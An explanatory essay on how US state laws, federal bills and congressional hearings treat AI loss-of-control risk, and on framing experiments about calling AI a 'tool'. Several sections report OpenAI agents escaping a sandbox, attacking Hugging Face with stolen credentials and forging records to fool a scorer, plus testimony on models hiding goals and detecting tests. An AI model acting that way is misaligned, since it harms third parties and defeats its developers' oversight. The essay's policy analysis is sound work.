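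New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was originally quite different from California's SB 53 but is now close to it. In March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The new thresholds match California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

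Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents reached the public internet. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as the first state law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems, and it contains probably the broadest description of misaligned AI in any of these texts. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, or pursues goals other than those they intended. The definition does not require any injury. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior",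 which includes a system hiding its true capabilities and objectives from its designers or operators.

A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill's prison terms resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). A ban of this kind doesn't depend on who sets a system's goals, because it prohibits building the system. The difficulty is instead defining superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to know when to stop.

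| Text | Whom it covers | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Developers above the same thresholds | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
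| AI Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | At least $1 million per day | Bill, introduced September 2025 |
| Sanders-Casar bill (US Congress) | Anyone who breaks its restrictions on developing superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison | Bill, unveiled September 2026 |

### A clause that disappeared twice

Wording in SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, came close to turning the strong causal claim into a legal test. The first type of safety incident that the bill would have required developers to report was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The original RAISE Act used the same phrase. Under either text, a developer would only have had to notice that the model was doing something nobody had requested, without proving that it had deceived someone or had a goal.

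Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and New York dropped the phrase from the RAISE Act when it replaced the original article. Some opponents of the California bill doubted that the danger was real. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports, and some technology executives dismissed them as science fiction. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom objected instead that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

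These objections are different from saying that AI is a tool. A person can think an AI system could have its own goals and still consider the danger too remote for legislation, or think small models are just as dangerous as large ones. But someone who believed AI can only do what people direct would presumably have found the word "hypothetical" convincing.

The phrase was also too broad on its own, because an AI agent may take hundreds of actions that no user requested, and nearly all of them are harmless steps toward what the user did request. Both bills therefore limited reporting to incidents that showed an increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. That limit would have kept reports to a manageable number, but it would also have left developers to judge how strongly one strange event indicates a risk of future catastrophe.

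### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and all three states define the term the same way. No court has interpreted the definition, so the answers here are a matter of interpretation unless they come from an official.

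The definition has four parts. One covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, but only if someone dies or is injured. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A third covers loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". On the plain wording, even a minor injury would be enough. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents for a while, and 700 of them attacked a company, but this does not count as loss of control under the definition because nobody was hurt.

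According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, legislators used late amendments to add the condition that a loss of control must involve death or injury. They had therefore identified the risk before they narrowed the duty to report it, which looks more like a political compromise than a blind spot.

The remaining part covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined these conditions soon after the attack and found some uncertainty in each.

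They noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Much better evidence came in late August, when the outside investigators reported that the agents had made trial forgeries and planned to make a stolen flag look honestly earned. This was deception aimed at a scorer that belonged to OpenAI.

It is less clear that the scorer counts as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", since it apparently never read the records that the agents expected it to check. The agents' mistake may not matter, because the law's wording seems to depend on the purpose of the deception rather than whether it worked. The agents certainly defeated one of OpenAI's controls when they escaped from the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which is more like burglary than fraud. They also used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, but Hugging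 Face was not their developer.

KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the law's exception for evaluations more narrowly, and the text supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exception makes sense for a study like Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where the researchers set out to provoke misconduct, since companies might run fewer of those studies if they had to report each success to the state. It makes much less sense for misconduct that surprised the people running the test.

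Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, on catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. They note that the attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to increase risk. Someone arguing for a report could answer that SB 53 names an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, and that hundreds of agents had just carried one out together. But the law sets no baseline for "increased" and no measure for "materially", so a company deciding whether to report itself would naturally interpret both terms in its own favor.

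California's emergency officials eventually sided with the company. One official told legislators on August 10 that the hack fell short, before the outside investigators had published their findings about forged records. Those findings might not have changed the answer, because they strengthen the case on deception but add little to the case on catastrophic risk. The office has since told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

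New York's amended law would probably lead to the same result, because it uses the same definition. It would not have applied anyway, since it takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The reasonable-belief standard would help when a developer suspects deception but cannot yet prove it, though not when everyone agrees on the facts and disputes how much risk they demonstrate.

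Most of these questions would not have come up under the original RAISE Act. The agents were plainly doing something nobody had requested, so there would have been no need to establish deception, and the original definition had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack was not good enough evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, but the vetoed bill had a similar condition about risk.

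The EU's answer depends on which model an agent was running. The Act's rules on high-risk systems do not apply, because a hacking test inside a company is not among the sensitive uses they cover. The rules on general-purpose models require providers of the most capable ones to report serious incidents. The Act defines those by their results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The more specific Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, and an attack that gained administrator-level access and copied private data looks like a serious breach.

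However, the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the test ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, its part in the attack probably triggered the duty to report. The same attack using only the research model might not have required a report. The EU also had no power to fine providers of such models until August 2026, so even a clear duty would have been hard to enforce in July.

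These reports go to governments, and one filed under SB 53 would not have told the public much. It must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The state exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year. OpenAI's voluntary statement of July 21 came sooner, reached more people and gave more detail than SB 53 would have required.

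### Changing the trigger

A month after that statement, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its confidential information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack without any argument about deception, injury or catastrophe. But its definition closely matches the last incident. Agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems, as they did with the shared software store in June, would fall outside it, and so would an agent that destroyed its own user's files. OpenAI did ask separately for stronger protection against models that get around a company's internal security.

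Arnold and Llerena propose basing reporting requirements on what a government would learn from an incident. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that demonstrate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The advantage is that nobody would have to prove what a model was trying to do before reporting an incident. At present, they write, developers often can't tell whether the law requires a report until an investigation is done, even though the report is what would start the investigation.

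Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the burden of reporting, since a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could face unexpected behavior every day, and the emergency office does not want to hear about every security problem. Many reports could be periodic, and a company busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. Arnold and Llerena would also let regulators change which events must be reported, since an event that is surprising this year may be routine and well understood the next.

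California's SB 53 requires an annual review of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, with the first due by January 1, 2027. Those definitions determine which companies the law covers. Newsom's spokesperson defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the required review leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition let the Hugging Face attack go unreported, and it will stay the same unless legislators decide to change it.

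On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither law depends on a definition of AI or on who set an agent's goals. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it has been open about the problem and that every major AI lab has found the same one.

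General laws like these can cover more than SB 53, but they apply late and are a poor way to find out what has been happening inside a company. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Under a definition that included loss of control without an injury, OpenAI would have had to report each incident.

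## Which risks have lawmakers raised in hearings?

Hearings are a better place than statutes to look for what worried legislators, because a statute contains only what they could agree on. The most quoted US hearing on AI took place on May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long criticized systems like GPT-4 as unreliable.

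### A question about extinction that became a question about jobs

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, began by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. He then listed harms such as disinformation, housing discrimination and voice-cloning fraud, and said perhaps his biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) contains the full text of what followed.

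At the start of questioning, Blumenthal read Altman his own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal said Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare in the long term."

The sentence comes from a 2015 blog post in which Altman worried about misalignment. He thought such a machine might not care about people either way, and might wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal. But at the hearing he answered the question about jobs. He expected the jobs of the future to be better, and said it was important to think of GPT-4 "as a tool, not a creature". He said people have a great deal of control over it, and that it does tasks rather than whole jobs.

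Blumenthal had interpreted Altman's sentence about extinction as a warning about unemployment before Altman said the word "tool", so the word can't have caused the misreading. Blumenthal seems to have read his own fear of job losses into the sentence. At most, Altman's answer helped the misreading persist, since a tool can put people out of work but can't have a goal that conflicts with theirs.

Nobody asked Altman why he had thought a machine might end humanity, whether OpenAI was building one like that, or how anyone would notice the danger in time. Marcus came closest when he told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman had never told them what it was. When Blumenthal invited a reply, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world." He said this could happen in many ways but didn't name one. Blumenthal thanked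 him and called on Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, who asked about elections.

In the hearing, Altman applied the phrase only to GPT-4. He told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most things, and not for present models. Afterwards, a reporter asked how soon AI could become self-aware if Congress did nothing. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*, he replied that it was very important to "keep talking about this as a tool, not a creature", no longer limiting the phrase to GPT-4, and that the worry about self-awareness was "the wrong frame". He was probably right about self-awareness, but a system can escape people's control without it. Asked for examples of "scary AI", he named an AI that could design new pathogens and one that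 could hack into computers, but didn't say whether a person would be directing them.

### Who else raised other dangers

Several people at the hearing did discuss AI that escapes human control. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, intentionally or not, to kill everyone. In his scenario people cause the disaster, but Altman's answer also covered what a model might do by itself. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, including one for whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules and whether he made a lot of money.

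Marcus told Hirono that he was frightened by AutoGPT, an early AI agent that let a language model write code and use the internet. He wanted an outside agency to check such products for security problems before release. Near the end of the hearing, he said the participants had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and called that appropriate, but he said more capable systems might not be far away.

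Montgomery used the tool framing most directly. "At its core, AI is just a tool," she said, and tools can serve different purposes, so Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. She praised the EU's approach, whose categories of intended purpose follow the same reasoning. Her argument supports the critics' concern about the framing, because rules about uses leave little reason to examine what a model has learned.

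But the senators were not persuaded. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, couldn't understand how IBM could oppose a new agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. He compared AI to a ladder, whose maker can be sued, and to a nuclear plant, which requires a license to build. Hirono called AI a "game-changing tool" but thought that rules about its uses would be too weak, because the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud. Both senators talked about AI as a tool but rejected the policy that Montgomery had based on that description.

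Toward the end, Hawley listed the risks he had heard: lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of people's behavior and opinions, and damage to free elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and immediately turned to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter included the question of whether people should risk losing control of their civilization. Marcus, who had signed it, corrected Hawley's account of what the pause would cover but didn't add anything to his list.

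The senators may have raised these risks because they were thinking about social media, which is a simpler explanation than the word "tool". Blumenthal, Dick Durbin, Chris Coons, Graham and others said Congress had failed to regulate social media and must not repeat the mistake. Most of the risks Hawley listed would also fit a hearing on Facebook. Altman objected to the comparison, saying it was tempting "to use the frame of social media" for AI, though his reason was that ChatGPT is a tool with which one user generates content.

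### New witnesses, same senators

The subcommittee met again on July 25, 2023, to discuss principles for regulation. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both feared that people could lose control of advanced AI. Blumenthal's opening remarks now included an out-of-control AI copying itself, alongside engineered viruses. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, which is a risk of misuse. Bengio discussed misalignment and who has access to powerful systems. Russell wanted, among other things, a kill switch that operators must use if a system replicates itself or breaks into other computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face three years later.

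The two hearings are worth comparing because the same senators led both, ten weeks apart. GPT-4 was still OpenAI's best model, and no AI agent had done anything dramatic in between. The biggest changes were the witnesses and a public statement at the end of May, signed by Altman and all three of the July witnesses, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Blumenthal apparently needed only to hear experts say plainly what they feared, without an incident or a new word for AI.

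Congress later became more concerned with competition. In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for licenses and tests. At a Senate hearing on competition in May 2025, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to a summary quoted by thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*.

In June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI that focused on how the United States could stay ahead. The opening remarks treated Chinese AI as a weapon of authoritarian control, and the proposed remedies included tighter export controls and a requirement that advanced chips report their location. Treating AI as a weapon assumes that somebody controls it, which left little room to discuss AI that nobody controls. But Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including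 the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and leave the world to contend with an independent AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require the most general systems to be aligned with human values.

Lawmakers continued to raise older questions alongside these. In September 2025, the month Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to test for loss of control, Hawley chaired a hearing on chatbots' harm to children, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). At the hearing, Blumenthal also called for testing before release, but to protect minors.

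### Eighteen state reports

A few striking exchanges can misrepresent what lawmakers care about. In a more systematic study, *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI, and read in full the reports that 18 of these states had published. They matched each mention of a risk, however brief, to one or more of the 24 categories in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 research documents. This let them compare the share of state reports that mention a risk with the share of research documents that do.

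| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
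| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The count of zero is remarkable because a single passing remark would have raised it. The researchers also included every report they could find, so the result isn't an accident of sampling. It is probably the best evidence about how officials think that critics of the tool framing have in this area.

Two other rows weaken that support. If the tool framing were the main reason no report mentioned conflicting goals, the committees should have readily noticed misuse. They did notice fraud, but only three of the 18 reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, all of which a person can cause with an obedient tool. Migineishvili and colleagues describe the pattern as neglect of severe but unlikely events, which explains most of the gap on both kinds of risk. It doesn't fully explain why three reports mentioned misuse on that scale while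 none mentioned conflicting goals.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the states. The repository's documents were written to classify AI risks, so they cover more of them. The committees had other goals, such as promoting economic growth (eleven of the 18) and improving government services (ten), and a state official could reasonably leave rogue AI to the federal government. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before the Hugging Face incident. The study also did not record whether a report called AI a tool. The Illinois committee compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have no goals, but this comparison may be a result of how the committee already thought about AI.

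Who the committees consulted may matter more. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. Researchers also paid little attention to risks from several AI systems interacting. Only 3 percent of the repository's documents mentioned them, and no state report did. Hundreds of cooperating agents were a large part of what went wrong in July 2026.

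Several committees nonetheless recommended keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person approves or supervises what a system does. This would help if a system had the wrong goal, a risk none of these committees had mentioned.

### Agents in somebody's hands

By spring 2026, lawmakers were hearing a lot about AI agents. Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an automated summary of a panel Senator Bernie Sanders held on April 30, reports that experts told him the main danger of losing control came from agents and alignment failures, not chatbots.

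On June 4, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity with "agentic AI" in its title. Chairman Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was to examine how such systems strengthen American defenses and enable more sophisticated threats, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, said an agent that finds unknown software flaws helps or harms the public depending on whether a defender or an attacker uses it, according to New Kerala (2026). Written testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described how a suspected Chinese group used an agent against Asian technology firms, and how the agent mapped its target and switched between hacking programs based on its own reasoning.

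This testimony describes agents that act with considerable independence, but a person chooses the target in each case, so it still fits the tool framing. Calling AI systems "agents" instead of "tools" therefore doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will hear about systems that choose their own targets. Five weeks after the testimony, OpenAI's agents got onto the public internet and chose their own targets.

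At a Senate Banking hearing on June 11, Elizabeth Warren pressed witnesses about advanced chips reaching China and about economic risks, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). These subjects are roughly what a banking committee exists to ask about, so her choice of them doesn't show that she overlooked other risks. Two days earlier, and a month before the attack on Hugging Face, Hawley had used the language of lost control in an essay on jobs, data centers and safety titled "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It", which his office reprinted in *Hawley Op-Ed* (Hawley, 2026).

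### The "Rogue AI" hearing

Lawmakers took up the subject much faster after OpenAI disclosed the incident. Two representatives, one from each party, proposed letting the government order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. On September 16, Sanders was due to host a private briefing for senators of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the incident. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no speaker from the big AI companies was on the program.

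Hawley had already opened an investigation of OpenAI when he chaired a public hearing titled "Rogue AI" on September 30. He mainly asked who should pay when an agent does damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes his answer: "At the end of the day, they're a product," so the people who make one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank. He planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

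In May 2023, Hawley asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Three years later he still favored lawsuits, although his concern had shifted from manipulated voters to rogue agents. He described AI in the language of ordinary consumer goods while chairing a hearing on agents that had acted against their instructions, so thinking of AI as a product evidently didn't stop him from seeing that danger.

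Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, explained that existing law may be hard to apply to AI agents because criminal laws against hacking usually require proof of intent and were written with human beings in mind. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Ohm urged strict liability for agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not need to prove intent or carelessness. This is stricter than Hawley's standard, because a company that had taken reasonable care would still have to pay.

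Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, told senators that current AI systems do not always pursue the goals people give them, and that they at times conceal this. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) argued that the danger would grow as companies hand AI research over to AI, which he thought about 50 percent likely by the end of 2028. He said human researchers now act somewhat like managers of AI employees. After that change, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and they would depend on those AIs to explain what was going on.

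He also expected misalignment to become harder to notice, because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He thought behavior in tests would soon give "almost no evidence" about behavior in new situations. That prediction goes beyond what researchers have shown so far, but the first part of his argument fits what Apollo Research reported about GPT-6 Astra.

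Kokotajlo called for far more transparency, comparing METR's six days at OpenAI to a visit to Jurassic Park by investigators who may ask about one dead worker but not about the other dinosaur escapes. He also wanted companies to devote less of their computing power to AI research and development, perhaps 10 percent instead of the roughly half that he said OpenAI and Anthropic now use. Neither measure depends on a victim coming forward, whereas Hawley's liability rule can do little about undetected misbehavior except make companies more careful in advance.

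Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, asked for independent tests throughout development and for companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in language that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand.

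The hearing also covered misuse. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, told senators that a hacker had used AI to attack the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The AI pointed the hacker toward the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but none worked because the utility had replaced its default ones. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked about fraud and harm to children. Blumenthal promoted the testing bill he had introduced with Hawley a year earlier, which also covers damage to "healthy labor markets", the harm he had called his nightmare in 2023.

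Senators who resisted slowing down talked about China, and mostly did not argue that AI was harmless or under control. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. In 2023, Blumenthal had made much the same point against a pause. Gallego doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. A lawmaker can accept that AI systems may act against their makers' wishes and still vote against new rules because of the race with China, so a lack of legislation is poor evidence that lawmakers fail to see the risk.

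### Hidden risk or missing evidence?

Lawmakers discussed loss of control in 2023 and 2025, but it became a leading subject only after July 2026. Critics of the tool framing can say that it hid the risk until an incident made the risk impossible to ignore. Skeptics can say that lawmakers were right to wait for evidence and changed their minds when they had it. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, the president of METR, told senators it was critical for them to have reliable facts about what researchers had actually observed, which is close to the skeptics' view of what lawmakers need.

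Some of the evidence was available earlier. Langosco and colleagues published the CoinRun experiment in 2022, and Anthropic published its blackmail study in June 2025. A critic can argue that people who think of AI as a tool dismissed such results as laboratory curiosities. But Summerfield and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, also doubted staged experiments, and politicians often wait until someone has been harmed before they act on any hazard.

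Lawmakers also paid more attention when experts spoke up, as they had in the summer of 2023. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the rising concern in Congress partly to public warnings by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley cited such warnings in his letter to Altman.

This record is evidence against the idea that calling AI a tool or product makes people unable to see the risk. Hirono, Hawley and the House committee on China all used that kind of language, and either the risk came up anyway or they wanted stronger rules than the language suggested. The framing could still make the risk a little less likely to come to mind. Transcripts can't show whether it does, because a senator who doesn't mention a risk may not have thought of it, or may have left it out because they had only seven minutes.

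Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, was concerned that companies may never report many of the incidents involving their agents. That would leave lawmakers unable to judge how common such incidents are, even if they described the agents in better terms.

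## Does calling AI a tool change which risks people notice?

Unlike a hearing transcript, an experiment can show whether wording changes what people notice. Researchers give randomly assigned groups the same facts in different words. If the groups worry about different things, the wording is probably the cause. No published experiment seems to have tested policymakers this way with the words "tool" and "agent". Almost all the available evidence comes from members of the public, and much of it is about crime.

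### A beast, a virus or a problem

The crime experiments that Maas cited are the best-known evidence that a metaphor can change what people want from government. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same statistics. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties. Of those who read about a virus, 56 percent did, and the rest proposed reforms such as better schools.

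In a second experiment, with 253 Americans online, the two reports differed by only one word, but the gap was almost as large, at 71 percent to 54 percent. Only 7 percent of participants said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics. A later study by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even on people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

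Another of the 2011 experiments comes closer to what critics fear about the tool framing. Before advising the city, 178 people chose one subject to investigate. Forty percent of those who had read about crime described as a beast chose police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of those who had read about it as a virus, so the metaphor affected what people looked into. But when Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last, the effect disappeared. They concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what comes after it. If so, the word "tool" should matter much more to an official hearing about AI for the first time than to a senator who has attended three years of hearings on it.

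Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They added a version that called crime a "problem" and ran four experiments. None found an effect of the metaphor in the main analysis. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average in the fourth experiment was 1.05 for people who read the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version.

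Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, pooling 350 of Steen's participants with 526 new ones and finding a small effect. It came mainly from one option, neighborhood watches, which 32 percent of the virus group and 20 percent of the beast group chose. Both teams had previously classified neighborhood watches as enforcement. Under that classification, the virus metaphor made people tougher on crime, the opposite of the original result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then collected new ratings, in which people saw neighborhood watches as closer to reform. Reclassifying the option restored the original direction. They had a reasonable case for the change, but the result is weak support for a general theory because its direction depends on how one answer is classified.

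In *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019) combined 91 studies, with almost 35,000 participants, that compared a political metaphor with a literal version. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect was 0.11. Metaphorical words alone had an effect of 0.04, which would put the average person who read the metaphor at about the 52nd percentile of those who did not. Broader metaphorical concepts, such as covering an election as a contest of strategies, had an effect of 0.22.

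The tool framing is a concept as much as a word. A hearing that deals only with users, uses and penalties applies it even if nobody says "tool", so 0.22 is probably the fairer comparison. Brugman and colleagues also found larger effects on beliefs (0.29), including beliefs about threats and blame, than on attitudes (0.10), such as policy preferences. Noticing a risk is closer to a belief than to an attitude, but only 23 of the studies measured beliefs, and the true average effect on beliefs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.46.

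Most of these experiments show people one frame at a time, which rarely happens in politics. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes, but the effects were small when frames competed, and effects on behavior were negligible. The senators who heard IBM's Christina Montgomery call AI "just a tool" also heard Gary Marcus warn about AI agents at the same hearing.

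### Different names for the same AI

There are fewer experiments on AI itself, and most measure something other than attention to risk. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". Participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as that it "is controllable by humans" or "has intentions". The term affected how complex and how controllable they thought it was.

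This is weaker evidence than it seems that a name can hide a risk of losing control, because participants got no information except the name. Someone who rated a "robot" and someone who rated a "sophisticated statistical model" may have pictured different machines and described both accurately. In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues had 622 people read about an automated decision at work, either assigning a maintenance job or evaluating an employee's phone calls. For each decision, only the name of the decision-maker varied. The name still affected evaluations such as trust. But neither experiment used the words "tool" or "agent", or asked people what might go wrong.

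In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues described the AI behind an artwork either as a tool the artist used or as an agent that created the work. The agent wording led people to assign less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who had built the system. In *Agentive Linguistic Framing Affects Responsibility Assignments Toward AIs and Their Creators* (2025), Dawson Petersen and Amit Almor had participants read about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice, with wording that presented the AI as either an agent or an instrument. The agent wording led people with little experience of AI to hold it more responsible, but made no clear difference to more experienced people.

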